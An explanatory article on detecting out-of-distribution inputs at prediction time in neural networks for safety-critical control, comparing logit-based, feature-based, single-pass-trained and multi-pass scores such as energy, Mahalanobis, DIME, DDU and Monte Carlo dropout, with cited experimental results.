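# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs at prediction time in deployed neural networks and real-time control

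## How does checking an input at prediction time differ from checking data during training?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the same source as a machine-learning model's training data. It is important for neural networks, the models behind most modern image recognition, because a trained network returns an output for any input of the right size, even one unlike anything in its training data. In a self-driving car, a delivery drone or an aircraft that lands by camera, other software then acts on that output.

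A training-time check inspects the data or the model before deployment, for example to delete mislabelled images or measure accuracy on held-out examples. A prediction-time check tests each live input after training, before the rest of the system uses the model's output. The safety literature also calls this check a runtime monitor or a safety monitor.

The idea is older than deep learning. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) observed that industry held back from neural networks because nobody could easily show that they would stay reliable in routine use. Bishop identified novel inputs as an important potential source of errors, proposed a numerical measure of novelty, and tested it on a system that monitored oil flow in pipelines. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) date the name "OOD detection" to 2017.

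### What a trained network computes

A network might sort camera images of traffic signs into three classes: stop, yield and speed limit. Each image enters as a long list of pixel values. Successive layers of arithmetic turn that list into a shorter list of features, which summarise whatever helped to tell the training classes apart. The last layer uses the features to compute one raw score per class, called a logit. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

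The softmax function then converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities always sum to one. With logits of 6, 2 and 1, "stop" gets a probability of about 0.98. Logits of 1, −3 and −4 give the same result, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The probabilities therefore only compare the available classes with one another, and none is assigned to "none of these". *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (Diers and Pigorsch, 2022) points out that when a classifier for cats and dogs is given an image that contains neither animal, any probabilities it produces are false.

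Classifiers often do not spread probability evenly across classes, even when the input is strange. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the top class received an average probability of 91%. They attribute this to the exponential in the softmax formula, which turns a small lead in the logits into a large lead in probability.

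In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a stronger result for ReLU networks, a very common family whose layers replace negative values with zero. Under a mild condition on the weights, multiplying almost any input by an ever larger number makes the probability of one class tend to 1. This happens because a ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. As the input is scaled up, it eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the logits grow at different rates for different classes, so the gap between the largest and the rest widens without limit. The proof requires inputs that can grow without bound. Pixel values are bounded, so for images the noise experiment is more direct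 evidence.

### What makes an input unfamiliar

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same probability distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, that leaves the relation between an input and its correct label, $p(y \mid x)$, the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. A stop sign looks different in the dark, but its correct label doesn't change.

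Semantic shift is a change in content, such as an object from a class that the training labels did not include. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, describe a network trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes with a fixed list of classes. A dog crosses the road, "dog" is not on the list, and so no answer the network can return is correct. (Terms vary here. Ferreira and colleagues call the dog a "novelty" and keep "semantic shift" for known classes in odd forms, such as an overturned truck. The broader usage is that of Yang and colleagues.)

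Researchers disagree about whether a check should flag covariate shift at all. Yang and colleagues report that most research focuses on detecting semantic shift, because engineers usually want a network to handle fog or darkness and would rather improve it than have it reject such inputs. They make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where it may be better to reject any input that differs from the training data.

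There is also a difficulty in the definition itself. "Out of distribution" describes where an input came from, and nobody can read that off a single image: a dark picture might come from a night drive, or from a daytime dataset with a few tunnels in it. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, note that the language of distribution shift suits statements about whole populations, such as a model's average error. A prediction-time check therefore measures something more modest, namely how unusual one input is compared with a stored reference. (Unusual is not the same as wrong, either.)

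### Four tasks that people confuse

Cleaning a training set is outlier detection, which means searching a finished collection for examples that do not belong, such as a photograph of a billboard labeled "stop". Yang and colleagues explain that an outlier detector has access to all the observations from the start, and that "ordinary" means similar to the majority of them.

Measuring accuracy on held-out data means running the trained network on labelled examples kept out of training. The result describes a population of inputs, and it carries over to future inputs only if they come from the same distribution. Even then, the held-out data must be chosen carefully. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a network to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They put all images of a given runway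 in either the training set or the validation set, never both. Images of the same runway are so alike that a random split would have put near-copies of training images into the validation set and inflated the network's measured accuracy.

"OOD detection" usually means checking a single live input. In the closely related task of novelty detection, a system must find inputs from new classes but need not classify those from familiar ones, while open set recognition requires both. Anomaly detection, also closely related, covers any departure in appearance or content from an agreed definition of normal.

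Drift detection checks whether recent inputs, taken together, still resemble the training data. If dirt slowly builds up on a camera lens, each image may stay within the brightness range of the training set, so a check on single inputs raises no alarm even though the weekly average has clearly fallen. For this purpose, Hodge and colleagues mention the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two samples of values and therefore needs a batch of inputs. Drift can also be abrupt, as when the lights fail in a warehouse where a robot is working. Evidence of drift is a good reason to collect new data and retrain, but it is not enough to decide how to handle the camera's latest image.

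### What each kind of check has to work with

A controller must sense, decide and act within a fixed interval called a control cycle. A prediction-time check has to finish in the same cycle as those steps, and most of its other limits also come from its place in the cycle.

| | Training-time check | Prediction-time check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | Usually available | Not available |
| Data at hand | The whole dataset | One input, perhaps a short history, and stored summaries of the training data |
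| Time | Hours or weeks | Part of one control cycle |
| Knowledge of OOD inputs to come | Only what engineers thought to collect or simulate | The actual input, but not whether it is OOD |
| If the check errs | Engineers can restore data, retrain and test again | The system may already have acted |

Both checks may use the same calculation, but they differ in what information is available and in whether anyone can still act on the result. Hodge and colleagues list the maximum softmax probability as a tool both for inspecting datasets and for examining a fitted model, and they note that many such methods can also run during operation.

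Engineers try to prepare for OOD inputs. Diers and Pigorsch fitted one of their detectors using photographs of food as stand-ins for all unfamiliar inputs, and it also worked on other unfamiliar datasets. Yang and colleagues caution that the success of this approach can depend heavily on how closely the stand-ins are related to the OOD inputs the network later receives.

### Why good test results cannot replace the live check

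The runway experiment shows that a network with a given error rate on held-out data can do slightly worse under one shift in its inputs and fail on most inputs under another. Dario and colleagues counted the network as wrong on an image if it missed the runway or marked one where there was none. It was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 ordinary test images. They then degraded the same images in five ways, at three strengths each. The error rate rose to 24.2% with light fog, 29.3% with the heaviest fog, and 81.6% with the heaviest random noise. Testing more ordinary images would have made the 20.2% estimate more precise, but would not have measured the error rates on degraded ones. The images were synthetic and the researchers chose the degradations, so these rates don't predict how often the network would be wrong in real flights.

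Engineers should include fog and noise in the tests, but other conditions will remain untested. Ferreira and colleagues argue that sensor data have so many dimensions that nobody can validate a network over its complete range of operating conditions. Formal verification, which proves properties of a system mathematically, has a similar limit. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that such proofs hold relative to models and assumptions fixed at design time. Even a perfect table of error rates by weather would help on the road only if some component could tell during the drive which row applied.

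### What the live check inherits from training

A prediction-time check has no independent idea of what is normal. It gets one from the training process, in up to three parts.

Checking an input at prediction time requires reference data to compare it with. One of the checks in the runway study computes each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. The team fitted a statistical distribution to each property over the training images and set limits at its extremes, for instance the outermost 1%. A live image triggers the alarm if any of its properties falls outside the limits.

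Many checks also use the network's own features or logits. A second check in the same study stores the logits of the network's correct detections on training images, encloses them in boxes, and flags any new detection whose logits fall outside every box. If training produced features that don't capture some aspect of the scene, a check built on them will tend to miss it too.

Finally, engineers have to decide how unusual an input must be to count as out-of-distribution. They often do this with a calibration set of in-distribution examples that they did not use to fit the network. Diers and Pigorsch fit their simplest detector entirely on the network's outputs for such examples, which leaves the network unchanged.

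Faults in the training data can also weaken the check at prediction time. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison of 20 OOD detection methods in which unreliable training labels clearly reduced detection performance, in ways that were hard to predict. Narrow reference data can also do harm. In the runway study, the training images showed 22 runways, and the ordinary test images showed 79 others. The four-property check flagged 19% of those test images, but the network was correct on roughly four-fifths of the flagged images. The narrow reference set is one likely reason, though the test set also included some images from outside the approach path that the system was meant to handle.

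Training-time checks remain necessary because a check at prediction time can't remove bad data that the model has already learned from. Before training their model, Dario and colleagues found that only about 64% of the 12,212 images supplied for training matched the specified approach path, and they removed the rest.

### From score to action

Hodge and colleagues describe an autonomous system as a loop of four stages: sensors capture the scene, perception software interprets it, planning software picks a course, and low-level controllers carry it out. A prediction-time check on a perception network belongs between perception and planning. It assigns the input $x$ a score $s(x)$, defined here so that more unusual inputs score higher. If the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the check flags the input and the system responds, for example by ignoring the network's output for that cycle. Latency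 is the time from receiving the input to having the result, including the time the check takes.

The false alarm rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that the check flags. Suppose three in-distribution images score 1, 2 and 5, and three OOD images score 3, 6 and 7. If the check flags scores above 4, it flags one of the three in-distribution images, a false alarm rate of one third, and catches two of the three OOD images. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 catches the third OOD image without adding a false alarm. Raising it to 5.5 removes the false alarm and still catches two OOD images.

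Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare scores without first choosing a threshold. It equals the chance that a random OOD input scores as more unusual than a random in-distribution one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the example, the OOD image scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.89.

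The AUROC depends only on how the scores are ordered. The digit classifier that gave noise a 91% probability still yielded an AUROC of 0.90 when Hendrycks and Gimpel used the top probability to tell digits from noise, because real digits mostly received even higher probabilities. But as Diers and Pigorsch stress, a working system has to make a yes-or-no decision about each input, which requires someone to set the threshold.

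Many papers, including the survey by Yang and colleagues, treat in-distribution inputs as the "positive" class, so their "false positive rate" is the share of OOD inputs that the check misses, not the rate of false alarms. The common measure "FPR at 95% TPR" is this miss rate when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, which means a false alarm rate of 5%.

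## How can one forward pass reveal an unfamiliar input?

Most systems discard a network's features and logits once they have the top class. A single-pass check uses them in a small extra calculation. Some checks need only the logits, while others compare the features with a summary of the training features, which engineers compute once, after training, and store with the network.

### Scores from the logits

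The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel applied to digits and noise. Written so that unusual inputs score higher, it is

$$s(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k$$

The check stores nothing except its threshold. It relies on the network spreading probability more evenly when an input is unfamiliar. This often does not happen, as the noise experiment showed.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it discards their overall level, even though that level might help detect an unfamiliar input. For example, an image with logits (5, 0, 0) and another with logits (10, 5, 5) both get a top probability of about 0.987.

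Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this level. They call it the energy, a term from statistical physics:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k} e^{z_k}$$

The first image has an energy of about −5.01 and the second about −10.01. Higher energy indicates a more unusual input, so this check ranks the first image as more unusual. Like the softmax score, it needs no stored training data.

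The logarithm of the top probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. In the example, the sum is −5.013 + 5 for the first image and −10.013 + 10 for the second, which both equal −0.013. Familiar inputs tend to have a larger top logit and a lower energy, so the two differences largely cancel in the sum. Liu, Owens and colleagues illustrate this with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The network gave a photograph from CIFAR-10 a top probability of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

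According to the paper, familiar inputs should have low energy because training raises the correct class's logit on every training image, which tends to lower the energy. Training does not guarantee this, because the loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, which stay the same if all of an image's logits rise or fall by the same amount. The energy score therefore assumes that the level of the logits tracks familiarity, even though the loss does not directly require it.

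The assumption held well enough to be useful in the 2020 experiments, which tested the CIFAR-10 network on six sets of unfamiliar images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the softmax score missed 51% of the unfamiliar ones on average and the energy score missed 33%. Averaged over all thresholds, the energy score's advantage was small, with an AUROC of 0.919 against 0.909, and softmax had the higher AUROC on two of the six sets.

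A score closely related to the energy score uses only the largest logit. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) note in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* that this score often performs much like softmax on small benchmarks such as CIFAR-10. It can do substantially better on ImageNet, a large photo collection with many more classes.

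### Scores from the features

A network may map several hundred features to ten logits, so two inputs can have the same logits but quite different features. Feature scores use the features to measure how unfamiliar an input is. Below, $h$ is the feature vector of the live input.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far $h$ lies from the nearest class, in units that allow for the normal spread of the features:

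$$s(x) = \min_k \sqrt{(h-\mu_k)^{\top} C^{-1} (h-\mu_k)}$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the average feature vector of training class $k$, and $C$ is a covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary around those averages, both individually and together. Suppose the training features have a standard deviation of 3 along one axis and 1 along another, with no correlation between the two. A live input 3 units from the class average along the first axis scores 1, because training examples often lie that far from it. The same distance along the second axis scores 3. The check stores the class averages and the matrix. As *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) explains, the check assumes that the features follow a mixture of Gaussians, meaning one or more bell-shaped clouds. A simpler version ignores the classes and uses one average for all the training data.

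Nearest-neighbour scores do without that assumption. The check stores the training features themselves, or a sample of them, and measures the distance to the $m$-th closest:

$$s(x) = \lVert h - h_{(m)} \rVert$$

Mahalanobis distance and the nearest-neighbour score can give different results when the features form an odd shape. If the examples of one class lie on a ring, a point in the middle of the ring coincides with the class average, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero. Its nearest-neighbour score would be high because no training example is near it. The nearest-neighbour method needs memory that grows with the number of stored examples, and it assumes that those examples cover the familiar region densely enough.

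Another option is to measure how firmly the features sit inside the region of the predicted class. The last layer divides feature space into one region per class, and the distance to a boundary is the smallest change in the features that would change the answer. *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (2023) introduced a score of this kind, fDBD. For predicted class $\hat y$, last-layer weights $w$ and average training features $\mu$, it is

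$$\text{fDBD}(x) = \frac{1}{\lVert h-\mu \rVert}\cdot\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c \neq \hat y} \frac{z_{\hat y}-z_c}{\lVert w_{\hat y}-w_c \rVert}$$

Lower scores indicate more unusual inputs. The sum averages the distances to the boundaries with all the other classes, and the first factor corrects for the tendency of features far from the training average to lie far from every boundary too. Suppose two inputs both have an average boundary distance of 2, but one lies 4 units from the training average and the other 8. Their scores are 0.5 and 0.25, so the second is more unusual. Only the average $\mu$ has to be stored from the training data, because the weights are already part of the network. The assumption is that, among inputs equally far from the average, familiar ones lie farther from the boundaries.

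Box monitors are cruder and very easy to inspect. *Outside the Box* (2019) proposed recording the range of values that each neuron takes during training, then flagging any input that pushes a neuron outside its range:

$$\text{flag } x \text{ if } h_j < \min\nolimits_j \text{ or } h_j > \max\nolimits_j \text{ for some neuron } j$$

The logit boxes in the runway study by Dario and colleagues use the same idea. A box requires storing only two numbers per neuron, but any combination of in-range values counts as familiar, even one that never occurred in training.

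### Methods that need more than one pass

Two of the best-known methods do not strictly belong in this family. One is ODIN, from 2018, which starts from the softmax score. The other is the original Mahalanobis method, also from 2018. Both adjust the input before scoring it. Sjögren and Trygg (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks Using Distance to Modelled Embedding*, give the formula for the Mahalanobis case:

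$$\hat{x} = x - \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x D(x)\big)$$

The software runs a forward pass and computes the distance $D$ to the closest class. It then works backwards through the network to find the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase that distance. It moves every pixel a tiny step $\epsilon$ in the opposite direction and runs the altered image through the network again. This is intended to reduce the distance more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, widening the gap between them. Each check therefore takes two forward passes and a backward pass, and Sjögren and Trygg regard the backward pass as a significant hurdle for systems with tight limits on time or hardware. The step size is also hard to choose without examples of OOD inputs. In its full form, the original Mahalanobis method also used such examples to decide how to weight the distances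 from different layers.

ODIN also uses temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant before softmax and adds almost no computation. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* cites follow-up studies that identified this as the key to the method. An engineer could keep the temperature scaling, drop the gradient step and use only one forward pass.

Another option is a separate model of the inputs, which engineers have used as a filter for decades. An autoencoder, for instance, compresses an input and then tries to rebuild it. After training on familiar images, it should rebuild those well and others badly, so the error in the rebuilt image, $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert$, can serve as the score. The approach works with any predictor, including one whose features are inaccessible, but the second model needs its own forward pass. Sjögren and Trygg add that the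 second model is not guaranteed to pick up the variation that makes the first one fail. A change in the sky, for example, might greatly alter the autoencoder's error without changing the steering network's output.

### Distance to Modelled Embedding, step by step

Sjögren and Trygg designed Distance to Modelled Embedding (DIME) to be added to a trained network without retraining, gradients or examples of OOD inputs. The "embedding" is the set of feature vectors that the network assigns to its training data. DIME assumes that these vectors lie close to a flat surface with far fewer dimensions than the feature space.

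The engineer runs all $n$ training inputs through the network once and records each input's $p$ features at a chosen layer. In an image network, a layer produces a grid of values for each feature, so the engineer averages each grid into one number. The result is a table $\Phi$ with $n$ rows and $p$ columns.

**Fit the flat surface.** A singular value decomposition finds the directions along which the rows of the table vary most, in order of importance. Keeping only the first $k$ of them gives an approximation:

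$$\Phi \approx U_k \Sigma_k V_k^{\top}$$

The $k$ columns of $V_k$ are the directions that span the surface, and they are the only part of this formula that the check uses. To choose $k$, the engineer sets the share of the variation that the surface must explain. If the first four directions explain 70%, 25%, 4.5% and 0.5% of the variation, a 99% target gives $k = 3$.

**Measure the residual.** For a live input, the check finds the closest point on the surface and measures the distance to it:

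$$\text{DIME}(x) = \lVert h - V_k V_k^{\top} h \rVert$$

A residual of 3.7 means little on its own, so the check converts it to a percentile by comparing it with the residuals of validation inputs, which are familiar inputs kept out of the fitting. If the live residual is larger than 990 of 1,000 validation residuals, only 1% of familiar inputs are at least this unusual. Sjögren and Trygg preferred this comparison to a textbook formula for the distribution of residuals because the formula requires normally distributed features.

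Suppose a network has two features, and its training features lie along the direction (0.8, 0.6). For a live input with features (1, 2), the position along that direction is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2, so the closest point on the line is (1.6, 1.2). The difference between the input's features and that point is (−0.6, 0.8), so the residual has length 1. An input with features (4, 3) lies on the line and has a residual of 0.

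An input with features (40, 30) also has a residual of zero, because its features are in the right proportion. But if all the training features lay between (0, 0) and (8, 6), this input is far outside the training range. A second measure, the distance within the surface, detects this by applying the Mahalanobis idea to positions on the surface. If positions along the line have a standard deviation of 2.5 in training, (4, 3) scores 2 and (40, 30) scores 20. A box monitor fitted to the same training features would also flag (40, 30), because its values are extreme, but it would accept (1, 2), because each value is within its own range. The residual catches (1, 2) because its features are in the wrong proportion.

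Combining the two distances was harder than this example suggests. Sjögren and Trygg tried several ways, such as taking the larger or multiplying the percentiles, but none helped in preliminary tests. They also replaced the flat surface with an autoencoder fitted to the features, but that didn't help either.

### How DIME performed

The experiments compared DIME with the softmax score, several Mahalanobis distances and Monte Carlo dropout, which ran each input through the network 30 times with random parts switched off. Sjögren and Trygg measured success by the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that the check flags.

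The first test used a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories, with all three kinds of shoe left out. The shoes then served as unfamiliar inputs, along with handwritten digits, random noise and blurred or cropped clothing. Most of the distance scores detected the shoes with areas under the curve above 0.95. Digits were harder, at 0.61 to 0.73, even though to a person they look much less like clothing than shoes do. Both class-based Mahalanobis scores failed completely on noise. Softmax and dropout failed on one of the two kinds of noise, while DIME failed on neither.

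The next tests used two larger networks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes. DIME was again consistently among the best methods, except on blurred and cropped images with the CIFAR-100 network. Softmax and dropout were the most reliable on those alterations, with all areas above 0.83.

In the last experiment, a network trained on a standard collection of parsed English labelled each word in a sentence as a noun, verb and so on. The unfamiliar inputs were tweets and random strings of words. On individual words from tweets, DIME and the distance within its surface both reached at least 0.80, against 0.66 for softmax, while the ordinary Mahalanobis distances failed. Sjögren and Trygg then pooled the features over each sequence by taking the largest value of each. DIME reached 0.93 on whole tweets but only 0.59 on random strings, where no other distance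 score exceeded 0.50.

The average differences across all the experiments are below. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this consistent if the two methods were equally good.

| Compared with | DIME's average lead in precision–recall area | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 30 passes | 0.002 | 0.168 |
| Mahalanobis, one average for all classes | 0.055 | 0.557 |
| Softmax | 0.060 | 0.088 |
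| Distance within the surface | 0.074 | 0.106 |
| Mahalanobis, class averages | 0.191 | 0.019 |
| Mahalanobis, class averages and gradient step | 0.238 | below 0.001 |

At the usual significance cutoff of 0.05, DIME beat only the two class-based Mahalanobis scores. The gap between DIME and dropout is tiny and not significant, which favors DIME because it needs one pass where dropout took 30. But DIME's lead over plain softmax isn't significant either, and softmax needs no fitting. The large lead over the gradient version needs some care because Sjögren and Trygg used a reduced form of that method, with one layer and no OOD examples for calibration, although they reported its best step size for each experiment.

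Keeping 99% of the variation worked best, and keeping all of it gave the worst typical result. That makes sense, because a surface that fills the whole feature space leaves no residual for any input. The choice of layer mattered less for DIME than for the other distances, but all of them had their best typical result on features from the network's second-to-last block, not the last.

### Networks trained so that one pass is enough

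All the feature scores depend on features that were learned for classification, not for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Training doesn't require a classifier to preserve a difference between two inputs unless that difference helps tell the training classes apart. The classifier may therefore give an unfamiliar input almost the same features as a familiar one, a problem known as feature collapse. Distances in feature space then can't reliably separate the two inputs.

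*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that sees two numbers, both usually close to zero, of which only the first determines the correct label. Given the input (1, 1000), an ideal classifier ignores the second number. That is right if the number is the temperature on a distant planet, but if it is a medical measurement, a doctor would want an alarm. The training data cannot show which case applies.

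Their method, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), makes two changes to training. It replaces the softmax layer with one reference point, or centroid, per class, and the network's answer is the class whose centroid is closest:

$$K_c(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert W_c h - e_c \rVert^2}{2 n \sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $e_c$ is the centroid of class $c$, $W_c$ is a learned matrix, $n$ is the length of the centroid vector and $\sigma$ sets the scale. The value is 1 at the centroid and falls towards 0 with distance. Unlike softmax probabilities, these values need not add up to 1, so all of them can be close to zero, which indicates that the input fits none of the classes.

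The other change is a gradient penalty, an extra term in the training loss that applies when the output reacts too strongly or too weakly to small changes in the input. Discouraging weak reactions is meant to prevent feature collapse. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call this explanation speculative, since the penalty leaves some directions of change unconstrained, but the penalty improved detection in their tests. With a network trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers as the unfamiliar images, DUQ reached an AUROC of 0.927 with the penalty and 0.861 without it. An ordinary softmax network scored 0.906, so using centroids without the penalty made detection worse. The penalty lowered classification accuracy by about one percentage point and made each round of training roughly four times as long. It requires gradients only during training, so DUQ still needs only one forward pass at prediction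 time.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, pursued the same goal more cheaply with SNGP, short for spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process. Many modern networks consist of blocks that add a correction to their input, $x + g(x)$. After each training step, spectral normalisation estimates the most that a block's weights can stretch any vector and scales the weights down if the figure exceeds a limit. If no correction can change by more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the change in its input, then for $L$ blocks

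$$(1-\alpha)^{L}\,\lVert x-x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x)-h(x') \rVert \;\le\; (1+\alpha)^{L}\,\lVert x-x' \rVert$$

The left side rules out complete collapse by requiring different inputs to have different features, but this guarantee is weak in a deep network. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and ten blocks, the features of two inputs may still be about a thousand times closer together than the inputs themselves.

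SNGP also replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. An exact version would compare each live input with every training example. The approximation instead passes the features through a fixed set of random cosine functions to get $\phi$, then uses a stored matrix $\Sigma_k$ for each class to compute the variance $\phi^{\top}\Sigma_k\phi$. On CIFAR-10, with images from CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar inputs, the precision–recall area rose from 0.835 for an ordinary network to 0.859 with spectral normalisation alone, 0.887 with the new output layer alone and 0.905 with both. In a language test where a chatbot had to recognise requests outside the services it offered, the AUROC rose from 0.897 to 0.969.

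*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, or DDU, simplifies this further. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, kept the spectral normalisation and the ordinary softmax layer. After training, they fitted one Gaussian cloud to the features of each class and scored live inputs by how thinly the clouds cover their position:

$$s(x) = -\log \sum_{k} q(k)\, \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_k, C_k)$$

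Here $q(k)$ is the share of training examples in class $k$. This score is close to the Mahalanobis score, except that each class has its own covariance matrix and the network is trained to produce features that suit the score. The softmax output is used separately to detect when a familiar input is ambiguous, such as a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9.

For networks trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs, DDU had an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.944 for softmax and 0.977 for an ensemble of five networks. DDU scored much lower when Mukhoti and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet with a deliberately difficult set of unfamiliar photographs. Its AUROC was 0.594 and 0.632 with two architectures, better than softmax at about 0.50 but not far above guessing. It was 0.517 with a third architecture, which lacks the $x + g(x)$ structure that spectral normalisation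 needs.

Gillis and Trappenberg's survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still places DUQ and DDU in the top tier of methods of this kind for OOD detection. The results look less favourable for judging whether a prediction is reliable. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022), Postels, Segu and colleagues degraded familiar images with noise, blur and bad weather, then tested whether each score was higher for wrong predictions than for correct ones. AUROC here is the chance that a random wrong prediction has a higher score than a random correct one.

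On degraded CIFAR-10 images, plain softmax entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, scored 0.782. SNGP scored 0.833, DUQ 0.773 and DDU 0.673. Dropout and ensembles did best, at 0.866 and 0.850. DUQ failed to train on CIFAR-100. In simulated driving scenes with changing light and rain, where the networks had to label every pixel, DDU scored 0.467, slightly worse than guessing. Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP was the only single-pass method to beat softmax entropy consistently, but in their driving results the two were nearly equal, at 0.853 and 0.854.

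These findings are compatible with the good detection results, which the same team also observed. Postels and colleagues suggest that features carry much information unrelated to whether the answer is correct. A score based only on the position of the features will respond to that information too. SNGP derives its uncertainty from the prediction itself, which may be why it performed better. A strong result on house numbers is weak evidence for choosing DDU for a controller that must handle fog and darkness as well as new kinds of object.

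### The best score depends on the network

Later comparisons have made it harder to recommend any single score. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared a new method with many existing ones on the same networks. The table gives some of their AUROC values on clean images, averaged over five sets of unfamiliar pictures. The first two networks are convolutional, an established design for images, and the other two are transformers, a newer design.

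| Score | RegNet, ImageNet | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-100 | Swin-T, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Energy | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Mahalanobis, newer variant (MDS++) | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| ViM | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

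ViM appends a residual much like DIME's to the logits, treating it as the logit of an extra class. The nearest-neighbour score ranks first of these six on one network and last on another. The one-layer Mahalanobis score is worse than guessing on both transformers, while a newer variant of the same idea leads on three of the four networks. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier offer a likely reason for such reversals. The Mahalanobis distance was known to be unstable on ImageNet until later work showed that rescaling the features removes much of the problem, so the raw features were more at fault than the principle. The ranking also changes with the images. Lee and colleagues found that several scores built on stored ImageNet features dropped below 0.5 under heavy corruption.

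Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier looked for a pattern behind the reversals by sorting the unfamiliar datasets into near, middle and far groups according to how much their content resembled the training classes. On convolutional networks, scores that compare the leading class with its rivals did best on near datasets, and geometric scores such as fDBD became more competitive on far ones. On fine-tuned transformers, scores based on residuals and reconstruction, the family that includes DIME, did best. DIME measures the part of the features that lies off a surface. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also used a similar surface to discard that part and computed other scores from what remained, which broadly improved detection on convolutional networks.

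They then tried to predict which scores would work well for a network from its training features alone. In some trained networks, the features of each class bunch tightly around their average, and the averages spread out evenly. The more pronounced this pattern is, the better scores that use class averages or boundaries work. A simple statistical model, fitted on one network architecture, used eight measurements of the pattern to produce shortlists of scores for another architecture, without any OOD data from the new network. The best score on the shortlist fell short of the best available score by 55 to 80% less than the strongest single fixed choice did. An engineer would still have to pick one score from the list, and that score could fall further short.

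## What do repeated passes and ensembles add?

A single-pass score depends on what one network happened to learn. Multi-pass methods compare the outputs of several networks, or of several random variants of one network, and treat disagreement as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Training pushes all of them towards the same answers on the training data but doesn't directly constrain their answers elsewhere, so they may differ there.

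Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, trained networks on carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, then had them predict a value far beyond the end of the data. An ordinary forward pass gave an absurd value with no warning. Repeated passes also gave an absurd average, but their individual predictions varied widely. This spread can show that the prediction is a guess, though it doesn't make the prediction more accurate.

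### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen units of the network to zero at each step, which helps to prevent overfitting. Engineers normally turn it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout, the method that Gal and Ghahramani proposed, leaves it on:

1. Switch off a random selection of units.
2. Run the input through the network and record the class probabilities.
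3. Repeat with a new random selection, for $T$ passes in all.
4. Average the probabilities and measure how much the passes differ.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network, trained with dropout in the usual way. Gal and Ghahramani showed that this method approximates a Bayesian model, which keeps a probability distribution over the network's weights instead of one value for each weight.

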